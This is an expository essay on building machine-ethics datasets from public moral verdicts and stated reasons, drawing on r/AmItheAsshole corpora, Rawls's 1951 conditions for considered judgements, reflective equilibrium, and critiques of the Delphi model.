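# Public moral judgements with stated reasons as data for machine ethics

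## Public verdicts, stated reasons and preference labels as data

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could recognise right and wrong and behave accordingly. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) describes two broad approaches. In the top-down approach, designers write the ethical rules themselves, often in a formal logic, while in the bottom-up approach the system learns from examples or interaction. The bottom-up approach needs data, which in practice means many cases, each with somebody's judgement attached.

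The bottom-up approach is appealing partly because rules are hard to write. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, point out that safety constraints have exceptions once a system leaves a narrow task, and that many mathematical definitions of fairness contradict one another. They also say that nobody had a way to measure a system's grasp of ordinary human values. A collection of judged cases would help measure this, however the system acquired its ethics, so the same data can be used for testing as well as training.

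The public is an obvious source of moral judgements, since people regularly judge one another's conduct and, online, often write down their judgements and argue for them. How much of that reasoning a model can learn from depends on what the dataset stores.

### One conflict, three kinds of record

Suppose Dana has promised to look after her sister's dog for a weekend. On Friday afternoon a friend offers her a concert ticket, and she cancels on her sister, who cannot find a kennel in time and loses the money she paid for a trip.

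A verdict is a person's answer to a moral question about a case, such as a stranger's answer of "wrong" after hearing the story. A stated reason, which research papers often call a rationale, is whatever a person writes or selects to justify a verdict. The stranger might add that the sister was relying on the promise and had no time to find anyone else. A second stranger might also answer "wrong" but explain that family comes before friends. Their different reasons could lead to different verdicts if the case changed slightly. If Dana had made the promise to a neighbour, the first stranger would presumably still blame her, while the second might not.

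A preference label comes from asking a rater to choose between options, and it records the choice without a reason. For example, Dana asks a chatbot what to do and gets two replies. Reply A advises her to keep the promise, and reply B assures her that she is entitled to her weekend. A rater who picks A may have thought that breaking the promise would be wrong, or may have just found reply B badly written, but the label is the same in both cases.

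Developers can turn such choices into a score. Hendrycks and colleagues did so with pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. Their model assigns each scenario s a number U(s), and training minimises

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and s₁ is the scenario that people ranked higher. When the two scores are equal the loss is about 0.69; when s₁ leads by 2 it falls to about 0.13. The formula takes in which option won and nothing else, so two raters who chose A on opposite grounds push its score in the same direction. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, make a related complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots on people's choices: a single reward number can reflect users' preferences only on average.

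### How r/AmItheAsshole reaches a verdict

Much of the public data in this field comes from r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, a forum on Reddit. According to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, the founder wanted an opinion from outside their usual social circle before airing a grievance, and one stranger replied. By 2024 the forum had about 20 million members (The New Daily, 2024). Its instructions invite people to describe any non-violent conflict they have been in and to give both sides.

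A thread starts with a post whose title opens with "AITA" or, for something the poster has yet to do, "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole?"). Readers comment and can include one of five codes. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the poster, and NTA ("not the asshole") clears the poster and usually blames the other party. ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames both sides, and NAH ("no assholes here") blames neither. INFO is a request for more facts. Most commenters also explain their verdicts. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) covers 1.26 million coded comments from well-discussed threads and gives an average length of 57 words, which is long enough to include a reason.

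Other readers vote comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot takes the code in the top-scoring comment and displays it on the post as the community's official verdict, or "flair" (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*).

Under that rule, the flair follows the single most upvoted comment, even if most commenters disagree with it. If Dana posted her story, 25 commenters might write NTA and 15 might write YTA, but the flair would be YTA if the most upvoted comment used that code. An upvote is, in effect, a preference label. It records that somebody approved of a comment, but not whether they liked the verdict, the argument or the joke. Researchers can take a post's verdict from its flair, as Nguyen and colleagues do, or count the codes across its comments, as Lourie and colleagues do.

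### What the main corpora record

Lourie and colleagues built the Scruples corpus from AITA threads dated November 2018 to April 2019. Each record in its main part contains a post's title and text, a tag for whether the event happened or is only being considered, usually a short phrase describing the action, and a count of the verdicts under each code. In one record, the poster had shut the door on a salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested", and all seven commenters who gave a verdict put the salesperson in the wrong. The corpus does not include their comments, because the extraction software counted the code in each direct reply to the post and kept nothing else.

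The 32,766 anecdotes have 626,714 verdicts in total. The median anecdote has only eight, so the more discussed half must have at least 79 per cent of all verdicts. In the development portion, 54.4 per cent of verdicts blame the other party and 29.8 per cent blame the poster.

Scruples also has a smaller part, Dilemmas, with 10,000 pairs of actions. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, picked the less ethical action in each pair, so their answers have the same form as preference labels even though the question is a moral one. For one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

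*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-line situations, of which 30,000 were AITA titles and the rest came from a confessions forum, an advice column and a collection of short stories. For each situation, crowd workers wrote between one and five rules of thumb. A rule of thumb joins a judgement to an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and the instructions asked for the sort of thing one would tell a five-year-old. Workers wrote 292,000 rules and labelled them on twelve attributes, including legality, cultural pressure and the share of people who would probably agree. That last attribute is a worker's guess about public opinion, so it should be used with caution as a measurement.

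Rules of thumb resemble stated reasons, and several later corpora contain nothing closer to reasons. But the rules aren't tied to a verdict on the whole case. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", they include that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Each could be used in an argument about the punch, but no worker recorded how they weigh against one another. Coverage is also thin. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found few rules for many situations, mostly supporting one side of the judgement, so its research team had to create rules for the other side by replacing judgement words with their opposites.

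In Moral Stories, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers a choice of norms from Social Chemistry 101 and asked them to write a seven-sentence story around one. The sentences state the norm, a situation, a character's intention, an action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. About 12,000 stories passed validation. This dataset does keep a reason, the norm, attached to a particular contrast between two acts. However, the workers started from the norm and invented conduct to fit it, rather than meeting a case, judging it and then saying why.

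Emelin and colleagues also tested how much the extra sentences helped a classifier tell the moral action from the immoral one. On stories with unfamiliar norms, accuracy was 84 per cent from the action alone and 92 per cent with the norm added. Some of that gain is expected, since the norm defines which action counts as moral. Adding the situation, the intention and the consequence raised accuracy to 99 per cent, but workers had tended to write good outcomes for moral actions, so the model could succeed by judging whether the consequence was good or bad.

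ETHICS, the dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, has more than 130,000 examples in five subsets named after ethical theories or ideas. The commonsense subset pairs each scenario with a label for whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Crowd workers wrote the short scenarios, and about 11,000 longer ones come from a Reddit forum, limited to posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. In the justice and deontology subsets, the model judges reasons themselves. For example, when someone asks "Could you walk my dog now?", the model must mark "But the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" as a reasonable excuse and "But the neighbors don't walk their dog" as an unreasonable one. This tests whether a model can recognise an acceptable reason, but it doesn't record anyone's reasons for their own verdicts. Successors include the Japanese dataset *JETHICS* (2025).

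The Moral Integrity Corpus collects judgements of machine replies rather than human conduct. As Adams and colleagues describe it, each record begins with a morally subjective question from Reddit and a chatbot's answer. Three crowd workers annotate each answer with a relevant rule of thumb, whether the answer agrees with that rule, and which broad moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty and so on) the rule involves. The corpus therefore records reasons from the people who assessed the replies, but these can be lost when annotations are combined. For their own benchmark, Adams and colleagues scored each annotation −1, 0 or +1 on every concern, added the three scores for each concern and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1. An answer that one worker found caring, another found uncaring and the third thought neutral scores 0.5 for care, the same as if all three had found care irrelevant.

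The largest collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million entries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, compiled it to train Delphi, a model that returns short moral judgements. They drew on Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS, Moral Stories and a corpus of social biases, and recast the source judgements in a common format with free-form or yes/no answers. A typical entry pairs a phrase such as "helping a friend" with an answer such as "it's good". One original judgement can yield several reworded entries, so 1.7 million is not the number of separate human judgements.

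| Corpus | One record | Who supplied the judgement | Does a reason survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples (Anecdotes) | Post and a tally of verdicts | AITA commenters | No |
| Social Chemistry 101 | One-line situation, rule of thumb, attributes | Crowd workers | As a general rule, without a verdict on the case |
| ETHICS | Scenario or claim with a label, or a ranked pair | Crowd workers; Reddit voters for long scenarios | Only as an item for judgement |
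| Moral Stories | Norm, situation, intention, two actions, two consequences | Crowd workers | Yes, but the norm came before the story |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Question, chatbot reply, rule of thumb, agreement | Three crowd workers per reply | Yes, as a rule of thumb |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Short situation and short judgement | Crowd workers of earlier corpora | No |

### Where the reasons go missing

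Several of these corpora can draw on the same AITA thread without using any of its comments, even though the commenters read the full post and argued over it. Forbes and colleagues take the thread's title. A crowd worker who has not read the post writes a rule of thumb about the title, and another worker may write a fictional story based on that rule. Jiang and colleagues then add both the rule and the story to the Norm Bank.

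Other projects keep only part of each thread. The corpus in *The blame game* (2023) keeps only the title, text and flair of 32,696 posts, so it omits even the spread of verdicts. Many teams also simplify the codes. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (2026), an analysis of 126,716 comments, merges NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH and drops INFO. This suits a study of who blames posters, but it loses distinctions that matter for other purposes. In Dana's case, NTA would mean that her sister was at fault and NAH that nobody was, yet both verdicts would get the same label.

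Corpora built from Reddit can keep the reasons commenters give for their verdicts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) stores the text of around 600,000 comments with the verdict in a separate field. This is probably the most useful arrangement, because a model can then learn from the argument without seeing the verdict code. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) starts from 10.3 million comments and selects those with a code and at least fifteen characters of reasoning. The threshold is low ("That was selfish" would pass), but it makes the reason part of the record. Reasons can also be recovered after a corpus has dropped them. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) uses a dataset that restores the full text of the AITA posts behind Social Chemistry 101, along with the comments and their authors. It contains 364,000 verdicts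 from 104,000 people.

A dataset that keeps comments can still give an unfair sample of reasons. In *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning*, Sabri and Bsher (2023) collected 270,709 posts with their top comments to train a model to write judgements with explanations. They removed posts where the verdict differed from the top two comments. The training data therefore contains arguments for the winning side but rarely the best case against it.

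### Predicting judgements and acting on them

All of these corpora record what some people judged. A model can use that record descriptively, to predict what people will judge, or normatively, to guide what a system does or advises. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts Scruples, similarly distinguishes what people believe from how one should act, and says Scruples addresses the former. Forbes and colleagues likewise present their rules of thumb as descriptions of norms, mainly those of English-speaking North America.

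A descriptive model might predict that 80 per cent of AITA commenters would blame Dana, and new comments could show whether the prediction was right. An assistant that tells Dana not to cancel because 80 per cent would blame her also relies on the premise that she ought to avoid what most commenters condemn, which no number of verdicts can establish.

In practice, it is easy to move from descriptive to normative use. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke Hume's distinction between what is and what should be, and place their commonsense task on the "should" side. But the labels record what annotators thought, and a high score shows that a model predicts annotators well. They also hope that such models may one day steer chatbots or restrain other systems, which would be fully normative use. Lourie and colleagues are more cautious. They leave the choice of norms to people, warn that one community's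 norms may be inappropriate for another, and say that nobody should deploy their models without careful evaluation.

The Moral Machine website collected choices about whom a driverless car should spare. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the researchers behind it argue that public judgements should inform decision-makers without deciding for them. They reject coding the results into cars because the public can be prejudiced or poorly informed, the site's visitors were self-selected, and the dilemmas leave out most of what matters on a real road. But they also argue that experts cannot know what people want without asking, and that expert bodies contradict themselves. A German commission on automated driving, for example, recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited setting one victim off against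 another. The researchers suggest that public preferences could break a tie in such cases, or at least start a discussion.

Stated reasons seem to matter more, if anything, under this modest role. Moral Machine respondents largely favoured sparing children over the elderly, while the German experts rejected any discrimination by age. An official who sides with the experts will have to explain the decision to people who disagree, and a percentage shows little about which objections to answer. If respondents had given reasons, the official could see whether their preference rested on the years a child has left to live, a special duty to protect children, or a mistaken belief about how the cars work, each of which calls for a different reply. Behavioral Scientist notes that conventional opinion polls often hide such reasons.

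## What makes a moral judgement considered

People put different amounts of care into public moral verdicts. One stranger reads Dana's post twice and tries to imagine the sister's weekend, while another only skims the title, yet a corpus may store both verdicts as YTA. Philosophers call the more careful kind considered moral judgements. The best-known attempt to define them is in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), by the American political philosopher John Rawls.

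Rawls wanted a reasonable method of deciding between competing interests. He thought the objectivity of ethics depended on whether such a method exists, and that the variety of moral codes did not settle the question. His model was inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion, which draws its criteria from judgements people already make in science and daily life. He thought ethics could likewise start from good moral judgements and work back to principles. To avoid circularity, he had to identify the good judgements without using the principles, so he described the people who make them and the conditions under which they judge.

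### The judge and the seven conditions

Rawls held that a competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence, because he assumed that ordinary people, like brilliant ones, have moral insight. The judge must also know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual results of common actions, as well as the particular facts of the case.

Reasonableness is a harder requirement. A reasonable person is willing to use the criteria of inductive logic to decide what to believe. Faced with a moral question, she looks for reasons for and against each possible course of action, and reconsiders her opinion if discussion turns up new evidence or reasons. She also tries to know her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings so she can allow for them.

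Finally, the judge needs sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Some of this comes from experience. For example, anyone who has lost a holiday at the last minute knows something of what Dana's sister lost. Where the judge lacks experience, she has to use imagination, without judging the worth of other people's interests by her own preferences. Rawls asks her to imagine each interest in the conflict and consider it as carefully as if it were her own.

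Rawls left moral opinions out of his definition of a competent judge. He wanted to support a principle by showing that competent judges seem to follow it, and that argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principle to count as competent. He also refused to define competence by race, class or institution, a practice he thought typical of ideologies.

Even a competent judge can decide badly when frightened or misinformed. A considered judgement therefore has to meet seven further conditions:

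1. The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of the judgement, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult and is likely to arise in ordinary life.
4. The judge decides after a careful inquiry into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
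5. The judge feels certain of the judgement.
6. The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have reached the same one in similar cases.
7. The judgement is intuitive with respect to ethical principles, meaning that the judge did not reach it by applying them consciously and systematically.

Rawls's stability requirement is strict enough that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest do not know, none of their judgements count as considered. The requirement that judgements be intuitive is again meant to prevent circularity, since nobody can honestly test a principle against judgements that people reached by applying it. A judgement can be intuitive in this sense even if the judge investigates at length, thinks about the effects of different decisions and uses a common-sense rule, such as that promises ought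 to be kept.

### Explication and the place of reasons

The next step after collecting considered judgements is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same judgement in each case. Suppose competent judges blame Dana for cancelling on her sister, would equally blame her for cancelling on a neighbour, and would excuse her if she had cancelled to drive an injured friend to hospital. The principle "keep promises to your family" doesn't cover the neighbour, and "always keep promises" doesn't allow for the hospital trip. "Keep a promise that someone is relying on, unless another person's need is much more urgent" leads to all three judgements. Three separate rules would too, but Rawls wanted explications to be as simple as possible and expressible in ordinary language that an average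 competent person can understand.

A successful explication gives some reason to accept its principles, because individual leanings tend to cancel out across many people's judgements of many cases. That reason isn't sufficient, so Rawls also asks whether competent judges come to accept a principle after open discussion, and whether it resolves cases that still divide them. His last test is whether, when a principle conflicts with some of their considered judgements, they come to feel that those judgements were mistaken. He gives the example of people who blame someone for a trait that the person could not have chosen to be without. When they are shown that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for such traits, they often withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

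Rawls's account creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes that stated reasons will bring public data closer to considered judgement. He writes that a considered judgement "does not provide any reasons for the decision". Typically, the judgement is that, given certain facts and conflicting interests, one interest is to have preference over the others. This looks rather like a preference label, although the person who makes the judgement must be disposed to look for reasons on both sides.

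One way to reconcile the two requirements is to treat stated reasons as evidence about the judge and the conditions, without making them part of the judgement. Rawls's text supports this reading well. He repeatedly describes behaviour that would be evidence of competence, including looking for reasons for and against. He also makes introspection the evidence for whether a judgement was intuitive, so a judge's own account of how she decided is relevant. If a commenter mentions both Dana's ruined evening and her sister's lost money, that is some sign that the commenter weighed both interests. A commenter who refers to a "cat" probably did not read the post.

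The reading also explains why the causes of judgements matter so little to Rawls. An explication is not a theory of why judges decide as they do, and he says that it makes no difference to the method whether emotion, upbringing or something else produced their judgements. A judge who misreports her motives therefore gives worse evidence about herself, but her judgement can still be explicated.

However, a judgement is less separate from its reasons than Rawls's sentence suggests. His standard form already includes facts and interests, which somebody has to select. The stranger who says that Dana's sister was relying on the promise and had no time to find anyone else is supplying those facts and interests. The stranger who says that family comes before friends is using a common-sense rule, which Rawls permits. Only a commenter who derived the verdict from a worked-out ethical theory would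 clearly break the condition. Most everyday reasons can therefore accompany a considered judgement, even if they are not what makes it considered.

Reasons can also help researchers choose between explications. The two strangers both answer "wrong", so a principle about reliance and a principle about family fit their verdicts equally well. Rawls would decide between the principles by collecting verdicts on the neighbour case. A researcher who has the strangers' stated reasons can guess those verdicts, which takes less work than asking but is less reliable. Judges can also hardly avoid exchanging reasons when they discuss a principle openly or try to find out whether a judgement rested on a mistaken belief. The evidential reading is sound for the judgements that enter the procedure, but too narrow for what happens to them afterwards.

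### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls gave a shorter definition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgements were now those in which people's moral capacities are most likely to appear without distortion. The person must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, which means being reasonably well informed, not being upset or frightened, and not standing to gain. Judgements made with hesitation can still be set aside. But considered judgements may now be anything from a view about one case to an abstract principle, and they need not be intuitive, that is, made without inference.

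The larger change in 1971 was to make revising both principles and judgements central to the method. When the two disagree, people adjust each to the other until they fit, and the resulting state is called reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, someone looks for principles that match her existing judgements and tidies up a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers every plausible set of principles along with the philosophical arguments for them, and her sense of justice may change radically as a result. Rawls admitted that nobody could complete such a review. The change from 1951 was partly one of emphasis, because the earlier paper had already let principles overturn some considered judgements.

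For public data, it matters just as much whose judgements count. In his 1951 procedure, Rawls studied the judgements of a class of competent judges. In 1971, he said that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author counted (quoted in Weissbord, *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*). In this form of reflective equilibrium, an individual works with her own convictions, so large collections of strangers' judgements have no obvious place in it.

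Later philosophers have tried to include the public's judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work that draws on surveys, and a study of disadvantage in which Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit revised their theory in response to interviews. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers use the public's judgements about cases but not its theories. Ordinary people may have no settled principles, and judgements formed without principles are a more independent check on philosophers' own views. Taken strictly, her proposal would favour datasets of verdicts over datasets of arguments. Its weakness, which any dataset shares, is that philosophers can revise their principles to fit the public's judgements, but the people who made those judgements are not there to revise them in response.

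Thomas Scanlon, another American philosopher, gives reasons a larger role. The Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that the method involves identifying considered judgements, learning more about them, and perhaps modifying them while considering principles that would account for them. Learning more about a judgement presumably includes asking the reasons for it. When two careful people reach different equilibria, Scanlon advises finding where they diverged, whether in their starting judgements, their later revisions or the principles they considered, and asking at each point who made the better decision. Verdicts without reasons would show that the two strangers disagree about Dana's neighbour, but would not help anyone find where they diverged.

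### Whether considered judgements deserve any credence

Care and coherence don't guarantee truth, and several philosophers have objected that Rawls gave considered judgements too much authority. As Weissbord reports, Peter Singer asked in 1974 why anyone should test theories against moral intuitions, when these could just as well be left over from discarded religions, from "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or from customs that once helped a group to survive. Singer added that two societies starting from different considered judgements could reach different theories, each of them "valid".

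Richard Brandt similarly argued that firmly holding a belief, including a moral one, does not make it credible, so fitting moral convictions together may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". He thought that people who want a justified morality should step outside their own tradition and examine it, and that a method built on intuitions would not let them do this.

R. M. Hare's objection to Rawls bears most directly on moral datasets. He accused Rawls of relying on a "cosy unanimity" among people who already agreed with him. Hare held that people's actual moral judgements can test only anthropological theories, which are about what people think they ought to do. Comparing a model's output with held-out crowd labels is a test of this kind.

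Defenders mostly reply that the critics have narrow equilibrium in mind. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, gives initial judgements no privileged status. They must fit with principles and with background theories, such as those about the nature of persons or the role of morality in society, and those theories need some support independent of the same judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that critics' own findings can enter the process. Singer argued in 2005 that people condemn pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but accept diverting the trolley towards him, because evolution shaped their emotional response to close-range violence. Someone persuaded by this argument can discount the footbridge judgement and still be seeking reflective equilibrium. Filtering out bad judgements before reflection begins would require moral and epistemic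 standards that themselves need defending.

Ronald Dworkin suggested another defence, which treats considered judgements as materials from which a community builds a coherent public programme, so they need not be observations of moral facts. Weissbord finds this inadequate because people's sincerity about their convictions is no evidence that the convictions are right.

The reply from wide equilibrium is fairly strong, but if the method can absorb any criticism, it begins to look empty. Singer made this complaint, and Scanlon concedes that it is largely correct. He points out, however, that the method still excludes some positions, including the idea that one class of judgements is justified before reflection starts. Reflection may also fail to make judgements more reliable. In a study cited by the Encyclopedia, professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and framing of cases,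 and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

These replies defend judgements that have been through a demanding process of criticism. Public verdicts in a corpus have not, so Brandt's and Hare's objections apply to them almost fully. A corpus can offer at most good starting material, so the conditions of 1951 are a useful test of its quality.

### An AITA comment under Rawls's conditions

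Someone might answer Dana's post like this: "YTA. You promised, and she had no time to find anyone else. I'd be furious if my brother did this to me."

The commenter faces no serious consequences for the verdict. Other users may downvote the comment or reply rudely, but that is only mild pressure. The commenter also doesn't stand to gain from the decision about the dog, though they may enjoy getting upvotes. A stranger on the internet may therefore meet these two conditions better than Dana's friends and relatives, who have to get along with her afterwards.

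AITA also does well on the requirement of an actual conflict. If a post is true, its author has had a real dispute, such as falling out with her sister over a dog, and such quarrels are common in ordinary life. WIBTA posts fit less well because the act has not happened yet, but the poster still faces a real decision. The forum may attract harder cases than Rawls wanted, since people with an obvious answer have less reason to ask.

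The comment falls short most clearly on inquiry. The forum instructs Dana to give both sides, but she writes her sister's side herself. Perhaps her sister had offered to find a kennel and changed her mind, or perhaps Dana has cancelled on her four times before. A commenter can use the INFO code to ask, and Dana may answer, but her sister still has no fair opportunity to speak. Adding more commenters does not solve this, because they all rely on the same one-sided account.

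Certainty is hard to assess from text. This commenter sounds sure, but the format encourages a definite code that doesn't record confidence, so a hesitant person may write YTA just as firmly.

A single comment cannot be stable by itself. To assess stability, a researcher would need the verdicts of competent judges on similar cases, and would first have to decide which cases are similar. The commenter's stated reason helps with that decision, because it identifies reliance and short notice as the features that mattered to them. The thread also gives some evidence of stability, but if 25 people clear Dana and 15 blame her, as in the earlier example, neither verdict looks stable. The displayed flair would hide that split. If researchers applied the stability condition seriously, they would lose many of the contested cases that make AITA interesting to them.

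The comment probably counts as intuitive. It appeals to the rule of keeping promises, which Rawls uses as his example of what a judge may apply, and it shows no sign that the commenter was applying an ethical theory.

The remaining consideration is the judge's competence, and the comment offers a little evidence about it. Its author noticed the sister's predicament and could imagine being in her place. But "I'd be furious if my brother did this to me" may equally come from someone reliving an old quarrel, and the comment gives no sign that its author considered Dana's side. A bare YTA would have given a researcher no evidence of sympathy or bias, and so no grounds for trusting it more or less than any other.

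### Delphi as Rawls's procedure at scale

Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, is the most explicit attempt to put Rawls's idea into practice with public data. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues say in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Rawls's 1951 procedure foreshadowed their framework. In their account, Rawls imagined presenting various people with various moral scenarios and looking for common patterns in their judgements, but he lacked the technology to do it. Crowdsourcing can now collect judgements in bulk, and neural networks can find the patterns.

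They give two reasons for starting from examples. Machines have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, such as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. Learning from many people's judgements also lets researchers rely less on their own, although they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible.

The team built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5 with further training on commonsense questions. That training was useful because moral judgements often depend on ordinary knowledge. Nobody can judge whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing what would happen. The team then trained the model on the Norm Bank. Given a description of an action, Delphi returns a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral claim, it returns agreement or disagreement.

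Small differences in the facts can change Delphi's output. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. To test this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context. When added context changed people's judgement of a simple action, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change.

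Delphi's main reported result is 92.8 per cent accuracy on held-out Norm Bank examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 79 per cent without worked examples, though this comparison is now only of historical interest. It is not entirely clear what the 92.8 per cent measures. The article's main text calls it the rate at which Delphi's answers match crowdworkers' labels. But the caption to the results says that human annotators evaluated 1,000 sampled items, and the methods section says that three crowdworkers rated whether each answer was plausible. If the figure comes from those ratings, the test was probably easier than matching a label, since more than one answer to a question can be plausible.

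Either way, the score measures agreement with crowdworkers, who are not the judges Rawls described. In summarising his procedure, the team replaced "competent judges" with "various people". The Norm Bank's compilers had no direct access to the original annotators, so they could not have screened them afterwards for reasonableness or sympathy. They note that critics have questioned the competence of judges in similar research, and reply that such studies reliably describe patterns of human moral judgement. That is a fair defence of a descriptive project, but Rawls chose competent judges because he wanted judgements that were likely to be correct.

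The cases are even further from his conditions. Training items range from "speaking" to "speaking loudly in a library". The first involves no conflict of interests, and neither gives the annotator facts to investigate or parties to hear. Most items describe a type of action rather than an actual dispute, so the exclusion of hypothetical cases would remove them. Some entries are not judgements that a person made. To teach the model to disagree, the team used partly automatic rules to reverse statements, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and supplied the answer "no, it is kind".

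Delphi also differs from an explication. It may reproduce many judgements case by case, as an explication should, but it does so through billions of numerical parameters. Rawls wanted principles that an ordinary person could understand, apply and argue about. Without such principles, competent judges have nothing to accept or reject after discussion, so his remaining tests cannot be applied.

Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi carries out only one half of reflective equilibrium, and describe it as a foundation for work that might complete both. Their results show why the other half matters. They asked Delphi 8,094 questions about whether people of 213 social identities have 38 rights based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its answers denied the right in 1.3 per cent of cases. Poor and homeless people were among the groups most often denied rights. Rawls expected individual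 leanings to cancel out across many judges, but prejudices the judges share will remain. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate of denial fell to 0.2 per cent, so part of the problem was that Delphi answered some questions about rights as if they were about how the world is.

The team tried two ways of adding top-down guidance to Delphi. For Delphi+, crowdworkers corrected answers to about 78,000 queries from the public demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and the error rate fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. A second system, Delphi-Hybrid, uses ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, judges them using both Delphi and the rules, and marks any contradictions. An optimisation step then finds the judgement that best fits the rest. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi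 rates achieving a greater good as acceptable, but genocide is wrong according to both Delphi and the rules, and the final answer is negative.

Delphi-Hybrid improved accuracy on deliberately difficult queries by 3.7 per cent and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0 per cent. The team regards the drop as a small loss, but it may not be a loss. In reflective equilibrium, principles are supposed to overturn some judgements, and an accuracy score based on crowd labels counts every such correction as an error. However, the system as described has no step in the other direction, in which a convincing case leads it to revise a rule, though people can edit Gert's rules by hand.

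### The critics of Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise the whole enterprise named in their title, using an earlier account of Delphi as their main example. One of their objections to the data is that short snippets leave out context that can change a judgement, and they cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They also point out that many of Delphi's answers are not moral judgements. Its answer for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is sensible health advice, and its answer for both Mormons and pregnant women is not to drink coffee.

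They also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the mean guess can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Morality has no such measurement, and the average view may support a widespread injustice, such as present-day discrimination against Roma people in parts of Europe. Rawls might have accepted the example but not the conclusion. He too combined many people's judgements, but he used only those of competent judges, only where they agreed, and he always allowed principles to correct them. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to unfiltered majority labels than to aggregation in general.

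Talat and colleagues' central claim is that a model that issues moral judgements cannot be merely descriptive, whatever its developers intend, because calling an action wrong says how people ought to behave. This seems right about Delphi's answers as users see them. Delphi answers "It's wrong", which expresses a judgement, rather than "most of these US crowdworkers would call this wrong", which reports one. A model could produce the report from the same data, so the problem lies more in the presentation than in the prediction. But they also argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, which a system that simply returns verdicts shuts off. Rewording the output would not meet that objection, because Delphi would still give users no reasons they could dispute, and nobody would be accountable for an answer that no individual annotator gave.

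In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) asked whether Delphi had at least learned consistent principles. They gave the model standard psychological questionnaires, rewriting each item in several ways to reduce the effect of wording. Their work resembles a search for the explication that Delphi lacks. They found what they call a surprisingly consistent framework. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty and authority. It accepted every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, but no statement that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. These are roughly the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, as one would expect given Delphi's annotators.

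Among the exceptions, Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong, which is a contradiction. It classified as wrong eleven of sixteen acts that human respondents in an earlier study had considered odd but not immoral, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Although it rejected harm for a greater good, it classified pulling a switch to divert a trolley from five workers to one as acceptable.

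The trolley answer is less of a failure than it appears. Delphi also classed pushing a man off a bridge to save the five as not okay, and human respondents likewise find pushing less acceptable, so the two answers together describe people's judgements well. They are a fault only if Delphi is supposed to supply a policy, and Fraser and colleagues argue that an algorithm should meet that higher standard. The rejected pair of statements about tradition is harder to excuse, since no coherent moral view, popular or otherwise, could lead to it.

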